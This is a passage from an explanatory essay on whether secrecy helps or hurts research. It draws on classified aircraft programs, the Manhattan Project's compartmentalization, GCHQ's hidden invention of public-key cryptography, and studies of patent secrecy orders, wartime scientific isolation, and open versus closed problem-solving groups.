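But an open program could survive a similar run of failures. NASA's first six Ranger Moon probes, launched between 1961 and 1964, all failed in public. Congress investigated, NASA reorganized the work, and the seventh Ranger sent back thousands of pictures. The inquiry was unpleasant for the engineers but may have improved the spacecraft.

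Tolerance for failure isn't always good, either. The D-21's sponsors were patient and got no pictures. The Avenger's managers tolerated bad news and didn't pass it on. Patience was justified with CORONA because its engineers learned something from most of the failures and someone with authority still wanted the result. Secrecy can protect a program like CORONA, but it protects one like the D-21 equally well, and people inside a program have difficulty knowing which kind they are working on.

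### Twelve successes out of how many?

A list of successful secret programs can't show how often secret programs succeed. The same list of 12 famous successes would mean a success rate of 60% if the government started 20 secret programs, but 20% if it started 60. Statisticians call it *selection bias* when the way cases turned out affects which ones get into the sample.

The cases above add some known failures to the list, but that doesn't necessarily fix the problem. In the following example, every success eventually becomes public, and so do six failures.

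| | If 20 programs started | If 60 programs started |
|---|---|---|
| Successes, all public | 12 | 12 |
| Failures | 8 | 48 |
| Failures that become public | 6 | 6 |
| True success rate | 60% | 20% |
| Success rate among public programs | 67% | 67% |

An outsider sees 18 programs either way, two-thirds of them successful. More generally, if *r* is the true success rate, *a* is the chance that a success becomes public and *b* is the chance that a failure does, then

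apparent success rate = ra / (ra + (1 − r)b)

The apparent rate equals the true one only when successes and failures are equally likely to become public, or when every program has the same result. Three-quarters of the failures become public in the first column, but only one in eight do in the second. Nobody outside the government knows *a* and *b*, which are needed to correct the apparent rate.

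Calculating the success rate of secret programs requires knowing how many were started, including those that ended before they produced anything. The government has much of this information. US law requires the Defense Department to report to the congressional defense committees every year on its special access programs. The public doesn't see the full reports, and some programs are so sensitive that the government won't admit they exist.

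A secret program can stay secret after it is canceled. Its technology may still be useful, or its failure might reveal to an opponent what the United States can't do. Often nobody has a reason to spend time reviewing the files for release. A successful aircraft usually has to be made public eventually, because other units must train with it, people see it fly, and both the manufacturer and the service have reason to publicize it.

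The D-21 shows how secrecy can make failures look like successes. While the details were still classified, an FAS page stated that the drone had flown "several successful operational missions". The US Air Force's museum now says that none of the four missions fully succeeded, as National Security Journal notes. The NRO didn't declassify its main records on the program until March 2019, nearly half a century after the cancellation, according to The National Interest's *The Mach 3 D-21 Drone Was a Secret America Cold War Spy* (2019). A list of successes based on the earlier account would have wrongly included the drone.

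Some of the bias probably favors failures. The most expensive ones attract inquiries and lawsuits, which is why so much is known about the Avenger, while a successful aircraft may stay secret for as long as it is useful. Lockheed's recent losses became public because the company has to tell shareholders about large ones. If the government had been reimbursing its costs, the same overrun might never have appeared in the company's accounts. Quiet, medium-sized failures are probably the most underrepresented, but that is a guess.

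Even a complete count of secret programs' successes and failures would have to be compared with a similar count for open programs with comparable technology, contracts and budgets. The comparison would also require a definition of success. Lockheed's A-12, for example, met its specification, but too late for its original purpose.

### The comparison nobody seems to have published

Cost growth would be easier to compare than success, because it is a number. An analyst compares the final cost with the official estimate at the start of development, adjusting for inflation and changes in the quantity ordered. Researchers have done this for many American weapons, using the Pentagon's regular reports to Congress on major programs.

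No published study seems to compare classified and unclassified programs in the same way. The main obstacle is the data. The legal definition of a major defense program excludes "highly sensitive classified" programs, so the standard reports leave out cases the comparison needs.

The individual cases are no substitute, because their cost figures measure different things, such as the price of a whole order for the U-2 and the price of a single missile for TSSAM. Rich's estimate of what security adds to a manufacturer's costs doesn't help either, because it concerns the level of costs rather than their growth. If managers budget for the extra expense, a secret program can cost more than an open one and still show no cost growth.

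The government could make the comparison itself. An inspector general with access to both sets of files could match programs by type of technology and contract, then publish only the averages. With enough programs in each group, the averages would reveal little about any single program.

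## Secret research: the atomic bomb and public-key cryptography

Aircraft designers usually know early what they have to build. Scientists in two other secret efforts knew less when they started, so their work was closer to exploratory research. One was the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The other was at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, where mathematicians discovered public-key cryptography in the early 1970s. It lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key.

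Work on the bomb was only partly exploratory. Its sponsors knew what they wanted, and in *Los Alamos From Below* the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that the wartime work was "not much science; it was mostly engineering". But the engineering depended on plutonium, an element chemists had isolated only in 1941. In the summer of 1944, measurements of plutonium forced Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, to give up its preferred plutonium design and rely on one it had given little attention at first.

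### Groves's reasons

General Leslie Groves, who directed the project from autumn 1942, enforced need-to-know far more strictly than Kelly Johnson did in the Skunk Works' shared building. The Nuclear Museum describes his policy as limiting each worker's knowledge to the absolute minimum the job required. The government's uranium committee had already been working under security rules that demanded strict compartmentalization since June 1940.

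His first reason was that spies and careless talkers can give away only what they know. He was just as strict about print. *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025), on the blog Isegoria, quotes the rules in his memoir. Nobody was to publish anything that disclosed vital information or might draw attention to any phase of the project.

He also believed that compartmentalization kept people focused on their own jobs. The government was paying for a bomb, and a physicist who got involved in another group's problems might learn a lot of physics without finishing any work.

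Groves seems to have known that the policy could hide trouble from him. He testified in 1954 that anyone who thought something would delay the bomb by even a day had a duty to telephone him directly, skipping every superior. That was a sensible precaution, but it only worked for people who knew what the project was for, since a clerk punching seemingly meaningless numbers into cards couldn't tell that he was delaying a bomb.

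### What the scientists said

Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, said after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb, although he had earlier favored secrecy himself. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that Szilard had the idea in 1933 and kept it quiet because of its military uses. After news of nuclear fission broke in January 1939, he pressed Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France not to publish on chain reactions. Joliot-Curie's team published anyway that spring. British physicists had shown little enthusiasm for Szilard's earlier appeals. They felt that interfering with open criticism would "pervert" science as well as slow it, according to Physics Today (1976).

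Szilard wanted secrecy toward outsiders. He objected to rules that stopped colleagues on the same project from comparing notes.

An episode from 1941 supports him to some extent. American physicists had been thinking about a bomb that used slow neutrons, which uranium absorbs more readily. Such a bomb would fizzle, because the heat would push the uranium apart before much of it had split. According to Ord, the Americans didn't consider fast neutrons for two years, until the British told them about the problem and its solution. The British had sent them their latest report. When no reply came, the physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States and found that Lyman Briggs, the head of the uranium committee, had filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Oliphant told Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley about the results, and the two lobbied in Washington for a much larger effort.

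This happened before Groves took over, and it isn't clear that a security rule caused it. Ord calls the committee badly run and short of resources, and a poor administrator can fail to pass on a report in an open program too. But because of secrecy, the scientists could not have come across the British results in a journal, as they otherwise might have.

The physicist Edward Condon objected to Groves's policy more directly. He came to Los Alamos from Westinghouse in 1943 to work under the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, and resigned within six weeks. The biographical article *Edward Condon* traces the quarrel to a conversation in Chicago between Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory there. Groves objected to the conversation, even though both men directed laboratories on the project, and Condon was upset that Oppenheimer did not stand up to Groves.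 Condon wrote in his resignation letter that the security measures would leave him depressed and ineffective, and that he would be more useful at Westinghouse.

By August 1943 Condon was back on the project, heading the theoretical section of Lawrence's laboratory, according to AIP's *Edward Condon*, a summary of his oral history. The laboratory was developing a way to separate uranium for the bomb, so he evidently could work under wartime secrecy, though not under the conditions he had found at Los Alamos.

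Another physicist, Gregory Breit, had left for what looks like the opposite reason, because he thought his colleagues were too careless with secrets. Breit ran the early American research on fast neutrons until he resigned in May 1942, citing slow progress and security concerns, according to Lewis's *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021). These resignations show that physicists felt strongly about the rules, but not how much the rules slowed anyone down.

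Szilard and Groves are also unreliable witnesses against each other. Groves had security agents watch Szilard, and when the agents suggested ending the surveillance in June 1943, Groves told them to continue "despite the barrenness of the results", according to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific records.

### The rest of the project

In *Groves and the Scientists* (1995), the historian Stanley Goldberg disputed accounts that dwell on the scientists' brilliance. In his view, Groves understood that their work was crucial but only one of many parts that all had to succeed.

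The budget supports Goldberg's view. According to Ord, about 60% of it went on separating uranium-235, the kind that works in a bomb, from the far more common uranium-238. The largest separation process alone took 27% of the budget, and 89% of that went on building the plant. Most of the people who did this work did not need the theory of how a bomb explodes. They could work from a specification of how much uranium was needed and how pure it had to be.

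Groves also cared about when the whole project would finish. Suppose physicists complete a design a year early, but the factory needs that year to make the uranium. The project finishes no sooner, so a rule that slows the physicists a little does not delay it.

This argument works well for the uranium bomb, which was fairly simple to design but extremely expensive to fuel. It is much weaker for the plutonium bomb. Plutonium was comparatively cheap to produce, but the bomb needed *implosion*, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts, and nobody had ever done that. The Americans finished the first uranium bomb and the first plutonium bomb within three days of each other, so the implosion physicists did not have a year to spare, and a rule that slowed them would probably have delayed their bomb.

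Compartmentalization may have hurt even the industrial work. Engineers developed several processes for separating uranium in parallel. No one realized until very late in the war that each was most efficient at a different stage, and that the plants would do much better if they passed the uranium from one process to the next. Ord doesn't blame compartmentalization for the delay, but people who know only their own process are likely to miss an improvement of this kind.

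### Open discussion behind a fence

Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to accept a different arrangement at Los Alamos, where scientists could talk to one another about their work inside the laboratory. The laboratory stood on a remote mesa in New Mexico, behind fences and under guard, and censors read the mail.

The main occasion was a weekly colloquium. In the Nuclear Museum's *Innovation Through Teamwork*, the historian David Kaiser says that Oppenheimer started it over the objections of Groves and other military leaders, some of whom wanted to keep the divisions apart so that nobody would learn too much about the whole. Only staff members above a certain level of training could attend. Ben Diven, who was one of them, guessed that there were some hundreds of them. A group leader would describe his group's work, and Haskell Sheinberg, another veteran, remembered that speakers always finished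 by listing their major problems and asking who could help.

Diven said that very often someone with no connection to the group would come up with an important idea. Neither he nor Sheinberg gives an example, and nobody can test Kaiser's claim that the bomb could not have succeeded without the colloquium. Feynman does give an example from just before Los Alamos opened. His boss at Princeton sent him to Chicago to learn each group's problems in detail. When one man explained a problem his group had been working on for three months, Feynman suggested another method, and the man solved it in half an hour.

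Talk also exposed errors. When his senior colleagues were away, Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, argued over his ideas with Feynman, who called them crazy when he thought so. Later, Niels Bohr asked to see Feynman before meeting the senior physicists, because everyone else was too much in awe of Bohr to disagree with him.

The arrangement was seriously vulnerable to spies inside the laboratory. Klaus Fuchs, a friend of Feynman's from his dormitory, was carrying secrets to Santa Fe for the Soviet Union in a car that Feynman used to borrow. Groves could fairly say that compartmentalization was meant to prevent this. But stricter rules would have helped only partly, since Fuchs was a theorist working on implosion and needed many of the most valuable secrets for his job. Locks would not have stopped him either. At first the laboratory kept its secret papers in wooden cabinets with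 ordinary padlocks, and Feynman found that he could tip a cabinet backward and pull the papers out through the bottom.

The Americans gained both from withholding their graphite result from Germany and from sharing the problem among themselves. In Aschenbrenner's example, Fermi's silence about graphite left a German mistake uncorrected. The Nuclear Museum adds that the Americans had trouble with graphite too, and solved it because their physicists consulted chemists, who knew about boron and other impurities. The German physicists didn't work with chemists in the same way.

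### Oak Ridge and the green water

Workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the uranium. The people in charge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and many of those under them did not know what they were making. Los Alamos sent instructions for measuring how much uranium-235 a sample contained, but Oak Ridge kept getting the measurements wrong. The physicist Emilio Segrè said he had to go and see for himself. The Army refused at first, because its policy was to keep Los Alamos's information in one place.

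When Segrè finally went, he saw workers wheeling a large container of green liquid, which was uranium dissolved in water. He asked whether they planned to handle the purified uranium the same way. When they said yes, he asked whether it would explode.

The Army knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb would need and had made sure that the plant would never hold that much at once. It did not know that water slows neutrons down and that slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more easily. Feynman said that in water, a hundredth of that amount could start a chain reaction. The radiation could have killed the people nearby, though the reaction wouldn't have flattened the town.

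Oppenheimer asked two groups to calculate safe quantities of uranium, and Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge, where he found a danger that Segrè had missed. Segrè had noticed boxes of uranium stacked in one room but not those on the other side of the same wall. Neutrons pass through walls, so the two stacks had to be treated as one when judging whether the amount was safe.

A lieutenant told Feynman that the colonel wanted him to give the staff rules to follow and leave out the physics. Feynman replied that nobody could follow the rules safely without understanding them. He also said, as Oppenheimer had instructed, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant unless the staff understood them. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Feynman then explained neutrons to the staff and told them to put cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, in the solutions and to keep the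 boxes apart. The engineers set up groups to make their own calculations and began redesigning the plant.

The boxes show why he was right about rules. Workers in adjoining rooms could both have obeyed "Keep no more than so many boxes in a room" and still created a hazard through the wall between them. Somebody who understands neutrons will think to look behind the wall. The Army had assumed that "less than a bomb's worth" was all the two sites needed to share. Its officers didn't realize that they had left out water, and the people who could have told them were at Los Alamos.

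Feynman told this story for laughs some thirty years later, with himself as the hero, and he may have embellished it. The story is also weak evidence about delay, since the fix was quick once the colonel had made up his mind. It is useful as an example of ignorance causing danger in the industrial part of the project, where Groves's policy otherwise made the most sense.

### The computing group

Feynman's other example is about speed. To predict how an implosion bomb would behave, Los Alamos had to calculate how a shock wave would move through the explosives and the plutonium in small time steps. IBM office machines did the arithmetic on punched cards. For each step, operators carried a deck of cards from machine to machine through about a dozen operations. The operators were mostly young soldiers with technical training, and nobody had told them what the numbers meant.

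Feynman says that the group had finished three problems in the nine months before he took it over. He had Oppenheimer get permission to tell the soldiers what they were working on, and they finished nine problems in the next three months. Their monthly rate rose ninefold, which he described as nearly ten times as fast.

Two historical articles from Los Alamos suggest that the real improvement was smaller.

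| Source | Before | After | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman | 3 problems in 9 months | 9 problems in 3 months | 9 times |
| Lewis | About 3 months per problem | About 3 weeks per problem | About 4 times |
| Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project* | Less than 1 problem a month | 12 problems in 4 months | More than 3 times |

Lewis also counts eight implosion problems finished by the end of 1944, which conflicts with Feynman's count of three. The machines had started work in April, so eight problems come to about 0.9 a month. Archer's 12 problems between April and July 1945 come to three a month, a bit more than three times that rate. Feynman may have remembered the first problem, which Lewis says took three months, and assumed the others took as long.

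In November 1944 the group had also begun using new multiplying machines that IBM had built for it. They could multiply three numbers together, and two of the machines could also divide. Until then, operators had to divide by matching the card with one from a table of reciprocals and multiplying by the reciprocal.

The group's leadership also changed in January 1945, when Stanley Frankel, who had designed the system, left. By Feynman's account, Frankel had stopped supervising anyone because he was busy making a machine print a table of arctangents, which the laboratory already had. Lewis adds that Frankel got on badly with the soldiers. Groves worried that learning other people's secrets would distract staff from their work, but Frankel's distraction didn't come from other people's secrets. Feynman, who got on well with the soldiers, took over supervising the calculations.

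The biggest practical improvement was to run two or three problems at once. Previously, most machines sat idle while one deck went around the room. Using a different color of card for each problem kept the decks from getting mixed up. If the machines had been idle most of the time, running three decks could by itself have nearly tripled the output.

Feynman could still be right. Lewis says that the soldiers came up with the colored cards, and that they began devising improvements after they learned what the work was for. Knowing the purpose may well have led to the change that sped up the work.

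The dates seem to support this too. By March 1945 the new machines had been running for four months and Frankel had been gone for two, yet the group finished no problems that month. Output jumped in April. Archer thinks Feynman probably gave his talk in March, which would fit, but nobody seems to have recorded the date. Archer ties his guess to the month when output was lowest, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks.

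One improvement clearly depended on understanding the calculation. Just before the first test of the bomb, the group had about a month to finish one urgent problem. When the soldiers found an error, they normally had to redo the work from that point. But they noticed that a wrong number affected only the cards next to it in the first cycle, then a few more in the next. So they recalculated a small deck of about ten cards around the mistake. The small deck cycled faster than the main deck of fifty, and when it caught up, they slotted in the corrected cards. Feynman, who had been away for a few days when his wife died in Albuquerque, came back to find three colors of card in circulation and the soldiers telling him to get out. The group finished the problem on time.

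Los Alamos also had a group of people, mostly women, who calculated by hand. Lewis notes that nobody gave them a similar explanation, although some were scientists' wives and may have had a good idea of the purpose. In a race against the new IBM machines, they kept up for two days, until they got tired. But their supervisor wrote out every step, and their leader, the mathematician Donald Flanders, redesigned the forms and chose faster calculators. Knowing the purpose probably matters less to people who follow a fixed procedure than to people who are free to change it, as researchers nearly always are.

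### Non-secret encryption

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key first. Armies and embassies sent keys by courier, which was expensive and risky. Cryptographers generally assumed that sharing a key first was unavoidable.

In 1969, James Ellis of GCHQ began to doubt that the sender of a message needed a secret to encrypt it, after reading a secret wartime paper from Bell Labs, as Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret* recounts. The paper proposed protecting a telephone call by having the listener add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the listener knew what he had added and could subtract it, so the speaker needed no secret. Ellis wondered whether written messages could work the same way. In 1970 he wrote two papers on the possibility of what he called non-secret encryption,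 and GCHQ eventually published them, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*.

Ellis had shown that it could be done but had no practical method. Clifford Cocks found one in 1973. The receiver chooses two large prime numbers, p and q, multiplies them, and publishes the product, n. To send a number m, the sender calculates

c = mⁿ mod n

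where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Only someone who knows p and q can easily work out which power turns c back into m.

With very small numbers, the receiver might choose the primes 3 and 11 and publish their product, 33. A sender who wants to send 2 raises it to the 33rd power, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, which is 8. From 3 and 11, the receiver can work out that the power needed to undo this is 17. Raising 8 to the 17th power and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 2, the number the sender started with. 33 is easy to factor, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to factor the product of two primes that are hundreds of digits long.

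In 1974 another GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper hears everything they say.

GCHQ kept its secrets mainly from outsiders. Its wartime predecessor, Bletchley Park, had divided staff into many compartments on a need-to-know basis. The blogger siginthistorian (2022) writes that postwar GCHQ instead vetted people when they joined and then had far fewer barriers between them. Staff still couldn't walk into any office and demand to read its reports, and the most sensitive work had extra protection. But Cocks, a newcomer, heard from a colleague about Ellis's problem, which experienced staff had failed to solve for three years. Like Overholser with Ufimtsev's book, he didn't have to prove beforehand that he needed the information.

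### The same discovery in the open

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who knew nothing of this work, published the idea of public-key cryptography and a method of agreeing on keys much like Williamson's. The next year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described RSA, of which Cocks's method is a special case. GCHQ had been ahead by about six years on the idea, four on RSA and two on agreeing on keys. It said nothing publicly about the work until December 1997, shortly after Ellis died.

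Some people doubted GCHQ's account. A repost of Singh (1999), in *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*, points readers to the security researcher Ross Anderson, who questioned it. Diffie accepted it, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. An internal paper that Ellis wrote in December 1977, which the American National Security Agency later released, gives the same history. Ellis wrote it after Diffie and Hellman had published, but he was writing for colleagues and could not have expected public credit, so GCHQ's claim is probably true.

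GCHQ seems to have done very little with its head start. In the same 1977 paper, Ellis wrote that people were now considering applications, but many worried about impostors. Someone could send you his own public key, claim it belonged to your friend, and read your replies. The calculations were also slow on the computers of the time.

In 1976 Diffie and Hellman had also openly published the idea of the *digital signature*, which helps with impostors by letting anyone check who sent a message. A trusted organization can use one to vouch that a key belongs to a particular person, and websites now rely on this. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, says that digital signatures never occurred to the British, and that they did not see their invention as a solution to the problem of managing keys. He puts this down to the people they worked for. Businesses and private individuals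 constantly deal with strangers, but an army knows who its members are and can order them to collect their keys.

GCHQ also had less reason than most to want its discovery widely used, because part of its job was reading other people's messages. Pessimists Archive reports that before the 1997 election, GCHQ pressed the British government to outlaw public-key encryption unless it held the private keys.

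Publication let people with different problems work on public-key cryptography without needing permission. According to the US Department of Defense profile *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, Diffie and Hellman's ideas underlie most of the security protocols in regular use on the internet. Researchers also proposed other public-key systems that GCHQ did not claim to have found first, including knapsack encryption, and they attacked one another's work. Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, broke the basic knapsack system in 1982, and a bank choosing a system could learn from that. GCHQ had capable codebreakers, but it had far fewer people than the outside world and a narrower range of uses in mind.

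GCHQ's experience is strong evidence that a few people can make a fundamental *discovery* under secrecy. Ellis needed an old paper and an unusual question, and Cocks needed that question and some number theory from textbooks. Neither needed a laboratory or hundreds of colleagues, and both could check most of their reasoning on paper.

Developing a discovery takes more people than making it, and the secret organization has to have a use for it. The Manhattan Project had the people and a customer who badly wanted the bomb, so secrecy toward outsiders did not stop its development. The rules that kept insiders ignorant caused more trouble, at least at Oak Ridge and in the computing room. GCHQ had few customers who would benefit from public-key cryptography. The people who needed it most were strangers doing business with one another, and GCHQ could not tell them it existed.

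## What experiments and patent data show about sharing and withholding information

Economists have tried to count how often hidden results would have been useful to other people, which GCHQ's single case can't show. They call an invention that builds on an earlier one *follow-on innovation*, and they usually measure it with citations, because patents and scientific papers list the closest earlier work.

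### Patents under secrecy orders

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office put more than 11,000 patent applications under secrecy orders. An order halted the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention. Violators faced up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Four government agencies reviewed sensitive applications, and if any of them recommended secrecy, the office issued an order, which the inventor could not appeal. About one in 25 applications received an order. Most of the orders ended on November 30, 1945.

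Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that common end date to measure how secrecy affected later invention. He compared patents kept secret for longer and shorter periods. A secrecy order delayed a patent filed in 1940 by about two and a half years, but barely delayed one filed in 1945. Comparing secret patents with open ones would have been misleading, because officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy. The secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same type and year.

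Among companies without contracts from the government's wartime research office, patents kept secret longer were less likely to be cited. A secret patent filed in the second half of 1940 was 6.5 percentage points less likely ever to be cited than a similar patent that officials had reviewed and left open. Secret patents filed in 1945 were about 6.4 points more likely to be cited than similar open ones, as one would expect if officials had chosen the important inventions for secrecy. Gross estimates from this difference that the longer secrecy of the 1940 patents lowered their chance of being cited by about 13 points.

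He found no such effect for companies with research contracts, or for all companies taken together. Contractors could ask permission to show a secret invention to others, especially military suppliers, and being able to share may have protected them from the effect. But they also had a government customer and other advantages, so permission to share may not be the whole explanation.

The loss was temporary. Patents filed three or four years later were less likely to cite an invention that had been secret for a long time, but the gap faded in later patents. Gross describes this as a lost generation of follow-on inventions. Secrecy did not change how often companies cited their own secret patents, presumably because their engineers already knew about them.

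Some companies changed what they worked on. Those with a large share of their wartime patent applications made secret were more likely to stop patenting in the affected technologies, and this lasted until at least 1960. The effect was strongest among small companies and those without research contracts. Gross also searched the chemical company Du Pont's product catalogs for chemical terms that first appeared in wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents were in the catalogs, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions.

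The secrecy orders seem to have kept the inventions secret. Words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents were no more common in books than other new technical words until 1945, when their use jumped.

The study's main weakness is that a secrecy order not only hid information but also withheld the patent and could keep the product off the market, so some of the loss may come from inventors having nothing to sell. The citation record is also incomplete, because patents did not list citations until February 1947. Gross avoided that problem by tracking new words in patent titles and got a similar result, but fewer than 100 of those words came from secret patents. He also could not establish the effect on American invention as a whole. The technologies with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

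### Scientists cut off from foreign research

Gross studied inventions hidden from outsiders, whereas *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) examines scientists who lost access to other people's work. The First World War split the scientific world in 1914 into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany. Foreign journals arrived very late, and organizers canceled international conferences. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies. This separation mattered because German scientists had won more than 40% of the prewar Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry.

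The researchers collected papers published in 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930, the citations in those papers, and lists of the world's university scientists. After 1914, the share of citations that went to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to the share for work from the citing scientists' own country. The titles of papers from the two camps also became less alike.

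Scientists kept citing enemy papers from before the war. If they had been refusing to cite enemy research they knew about, they should have stopped citing those papers too. The researchers conclude that most of the drop in citations came from not knowing about the new work.

They tested whether this hurt research by comparing fields that had relied on the best foreign work with fields that had relied on the best domestic work. American biochemists, for example, had depended heavily on research from the other camp, while American biologists had depended more on domestic research. The estimates imply that the biochemists' output of papers in leading journals fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on enemy research also produced less Nobel-nominated work and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

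Scientists who had depended on the most-cited 1% of papers lost at least twice as much output as those who had depended on the top 3% or 5%. The most productive scientists also lost far more papers than their less productive colleagues, though partly because they had more to lose.

A world war disrupts research in many ways, and no comparison can account for all of them. Iaria and colleagues found similar results when they allowed for different changes in each camp and field, and when they left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons. But scientists lost visits and conversations as well as journals, and the study can't separate the effects of those losses.

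A secret project usually keeps its access to published work, as Lockheed did when it used Ufimtsev's theory. The 30% decline is therefore a poor estimate of how much secrecy harms the project itself. It is better evidence of how much other people might lose if a leading group stopped publishing, though the case is extreme because half the scientific world lost contact with the other half at once.

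The two studies suggest that secrecy toward outsiders mainly hurts the outsiders. The secret group is hurt later and less directly, because it misses the improvements that outsiders would have made and published. It loses more if many groups stop sharing at once, as in the earlier example of ten research groups.

### A contest to write an algorithm

Neither study provides much evidence about hiding one colleague's work from another. *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) is the most useful experiment on that question because it varied whether people developing algorithms for the same problem could see each other's progress.

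The contest ran for two weeks on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete to solve problems for prizes. Harvard Medical School supplied the problem, which was to write a program to identify the gene segments making up a genetic sequence. Each program had to process 100,000 sequences, and the website scored it automatically for accuracy and speed. Of the 733 people who signed up, a little under half were professionals and the rest were students.

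The researchers ranked the participants by their previous results, divided the ranking into sets of three, and randomly assigned one person from each set to each of three groups. This made the groups, of about 245 people each, similar in overall skill.

In the closed group, nobody could see anyone else's code until the contest ended, and contacting a competitor meant disqualification. In the open group, everyone could read each program as soon as its author submitted it. The third group worked under the closed rule for the first week and the open rule for the second. TopCoder insisted on showing scores and rankings to everyone, so even people in the closed group knew how far behind the leader they were.

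Each group had $1,000 a week in prize money. In the closed group, it all went to the five best programs. In the open group, half went to the five best programs and half to the people whose earlier code the winners said they had used.

| | Closed | Closed, then open | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Times someone opened another person's code | 0 | 654 | 1,359 |
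| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score (contest best = 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score needed to be in the top tenth | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The open rule led fewer people to submit programs, and those who did submitted about three each, compared with about seven in the closed group. They also reported working an average of 10 hours instead of 14, although only 60% of participants answered that question. People have less reason to work on a good idea if they know rivals can copy it within minutes.

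Even so, the open group wrote much better programs. Of its 33 active members, 30 read other people's code, and on average they opened 34 programs each. They did most of this reading in the first week and mainly read early programs and those with high scores. The best programmers' scores then rose together. In the closed group, scores went up and down separately, as people tried things that others might already have found useless.

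Three experts checked every program for ten basic techniques and counted each combination as one approach. They found 19 approaches in the open group and 27 in the closed one. But the open group also submitted far fewer programs, and it tried a new approach about once every five submissions, compared with once every twelve in the closed group. Boudreau and Lakhani acknowledge that some of the lost variety may reflect the open group's lower effort.

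They also found signs that people were copying what worked. Two programs picked at random had about a 15% chance of using the same approach in the open group, compared with about 10% in the closed group. When the approaches are ranked by the best score anyone in the contest achieved with each, every program in the open group used one from the top half.

The experiment had hundreds of participants but only one group under each rule, which is a serious weakness because members of the open group affected one another. If one person happened to post an excellent program early, dozens of others could improve on it, and a second open group without that person might have done much worse. The third group gives some reassurance, since its best score and number of submissions fell between those of the other two.

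The groups also differed in more than access to code, just as several things changed at once in Feynman's computing group at Los Alamos. The open group had smaller prizes for the best programs and a separate reward for helping others, so we can't tell how much of the fall in effort came from disclosure alone. People on a salary might mind sharing less than contestants do, although they still care about credit.

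Boudreau and Lakhani warn against generalizing from the open group's higher scores. Converging on a popular approach worked because the approach was good. The contest also had a fixed goal and an exact score, both often missing in exploratory research, so participants could quickly tell which programs were worth copying.

Subject to those limits, the contest is direct evidence against the assumption that internal compartmentalization does little harm. The closed group worked longer, submitted three times as many programs and tried more ideas, but its best result was still 29 points lower. Strict compartmentalization could produce worse results, because it might hide the scores as well as the code.

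### How a group can settle too early

Sharing everything can also make a group's answer worse. In a computer model published in 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman compared a group in which everyone could see everyone else's solution with one in which each member could see only a few neighbors' solutions. According to *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, the group with fewer connections did better in the long run.

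To see why, suppose several people are each building a model to predict sales, and each can include or leave out any of three pieces of information, A, B and C. In each round, a person can add or remove one piece, or copy someone else's whole model. Nobody keeps a change that lowers their model's score.

| Items in the model | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| A | 50 |
| B | 30 |
| C | 35 |
| A and B | 45 |
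| A and C | 45 |
| B and C | 60 |
| A, B and C | 90 |

Ann starts with A and scores 50. Ben starts with B and scores 30.

If Ben can see Ann's score, he copies her model and gains 20 points at once, and so does everyone else. Now they all have A and try to improve it. Removing A gives 40, and adding B or C gives 45. Every available change lowers the score, so the whole group stops at 50, although a model only two steps away scores 90.

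If Ben can't see Ann's model, he has to improve his own. He might add C, which takes him to 60, and then A, which takes him to 90. His neighbors copy him, their neighbors copy them, and eventually Ann has the better model too. Ben might have taken a different step and got stuck, but when a group starts from many different places, it's more likely that somebody will find a better model.

The group doesn't fail because people stop trying. It fails because they all search in the same place.

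In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) tested the idea on 180 people trained in statistics. They ran eight trials, each with a different prediction problem. In each trial, members of one group saw the best solutions from the whole group, while members of another group of the same size each saw only the solutions of four neighbors. Most groups had ten members. One problem was to predict a large company's weekly sales from 14 possible variables, which could be combined in 16,384 ways. Everyone had 15 rounds to change one variable at a time or copy someone else.

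Full sharing gave groups a fast start. After the first round, 64% of their members had copied the best solution available, and their average score was 69% better than that of the less connected groups. The fully connected groups then mostly stopped improving, and the less connected groups ended with a better solution in all eight trials, by 20% on average. The less connected groups found the best possible solution in four trials, while the fully connected groups never found it.

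Both kinds of group spent the same share of their turns trying new solutions, but the less connected groups tried 36% more distinct solutions because their members were not all starting from the same one.

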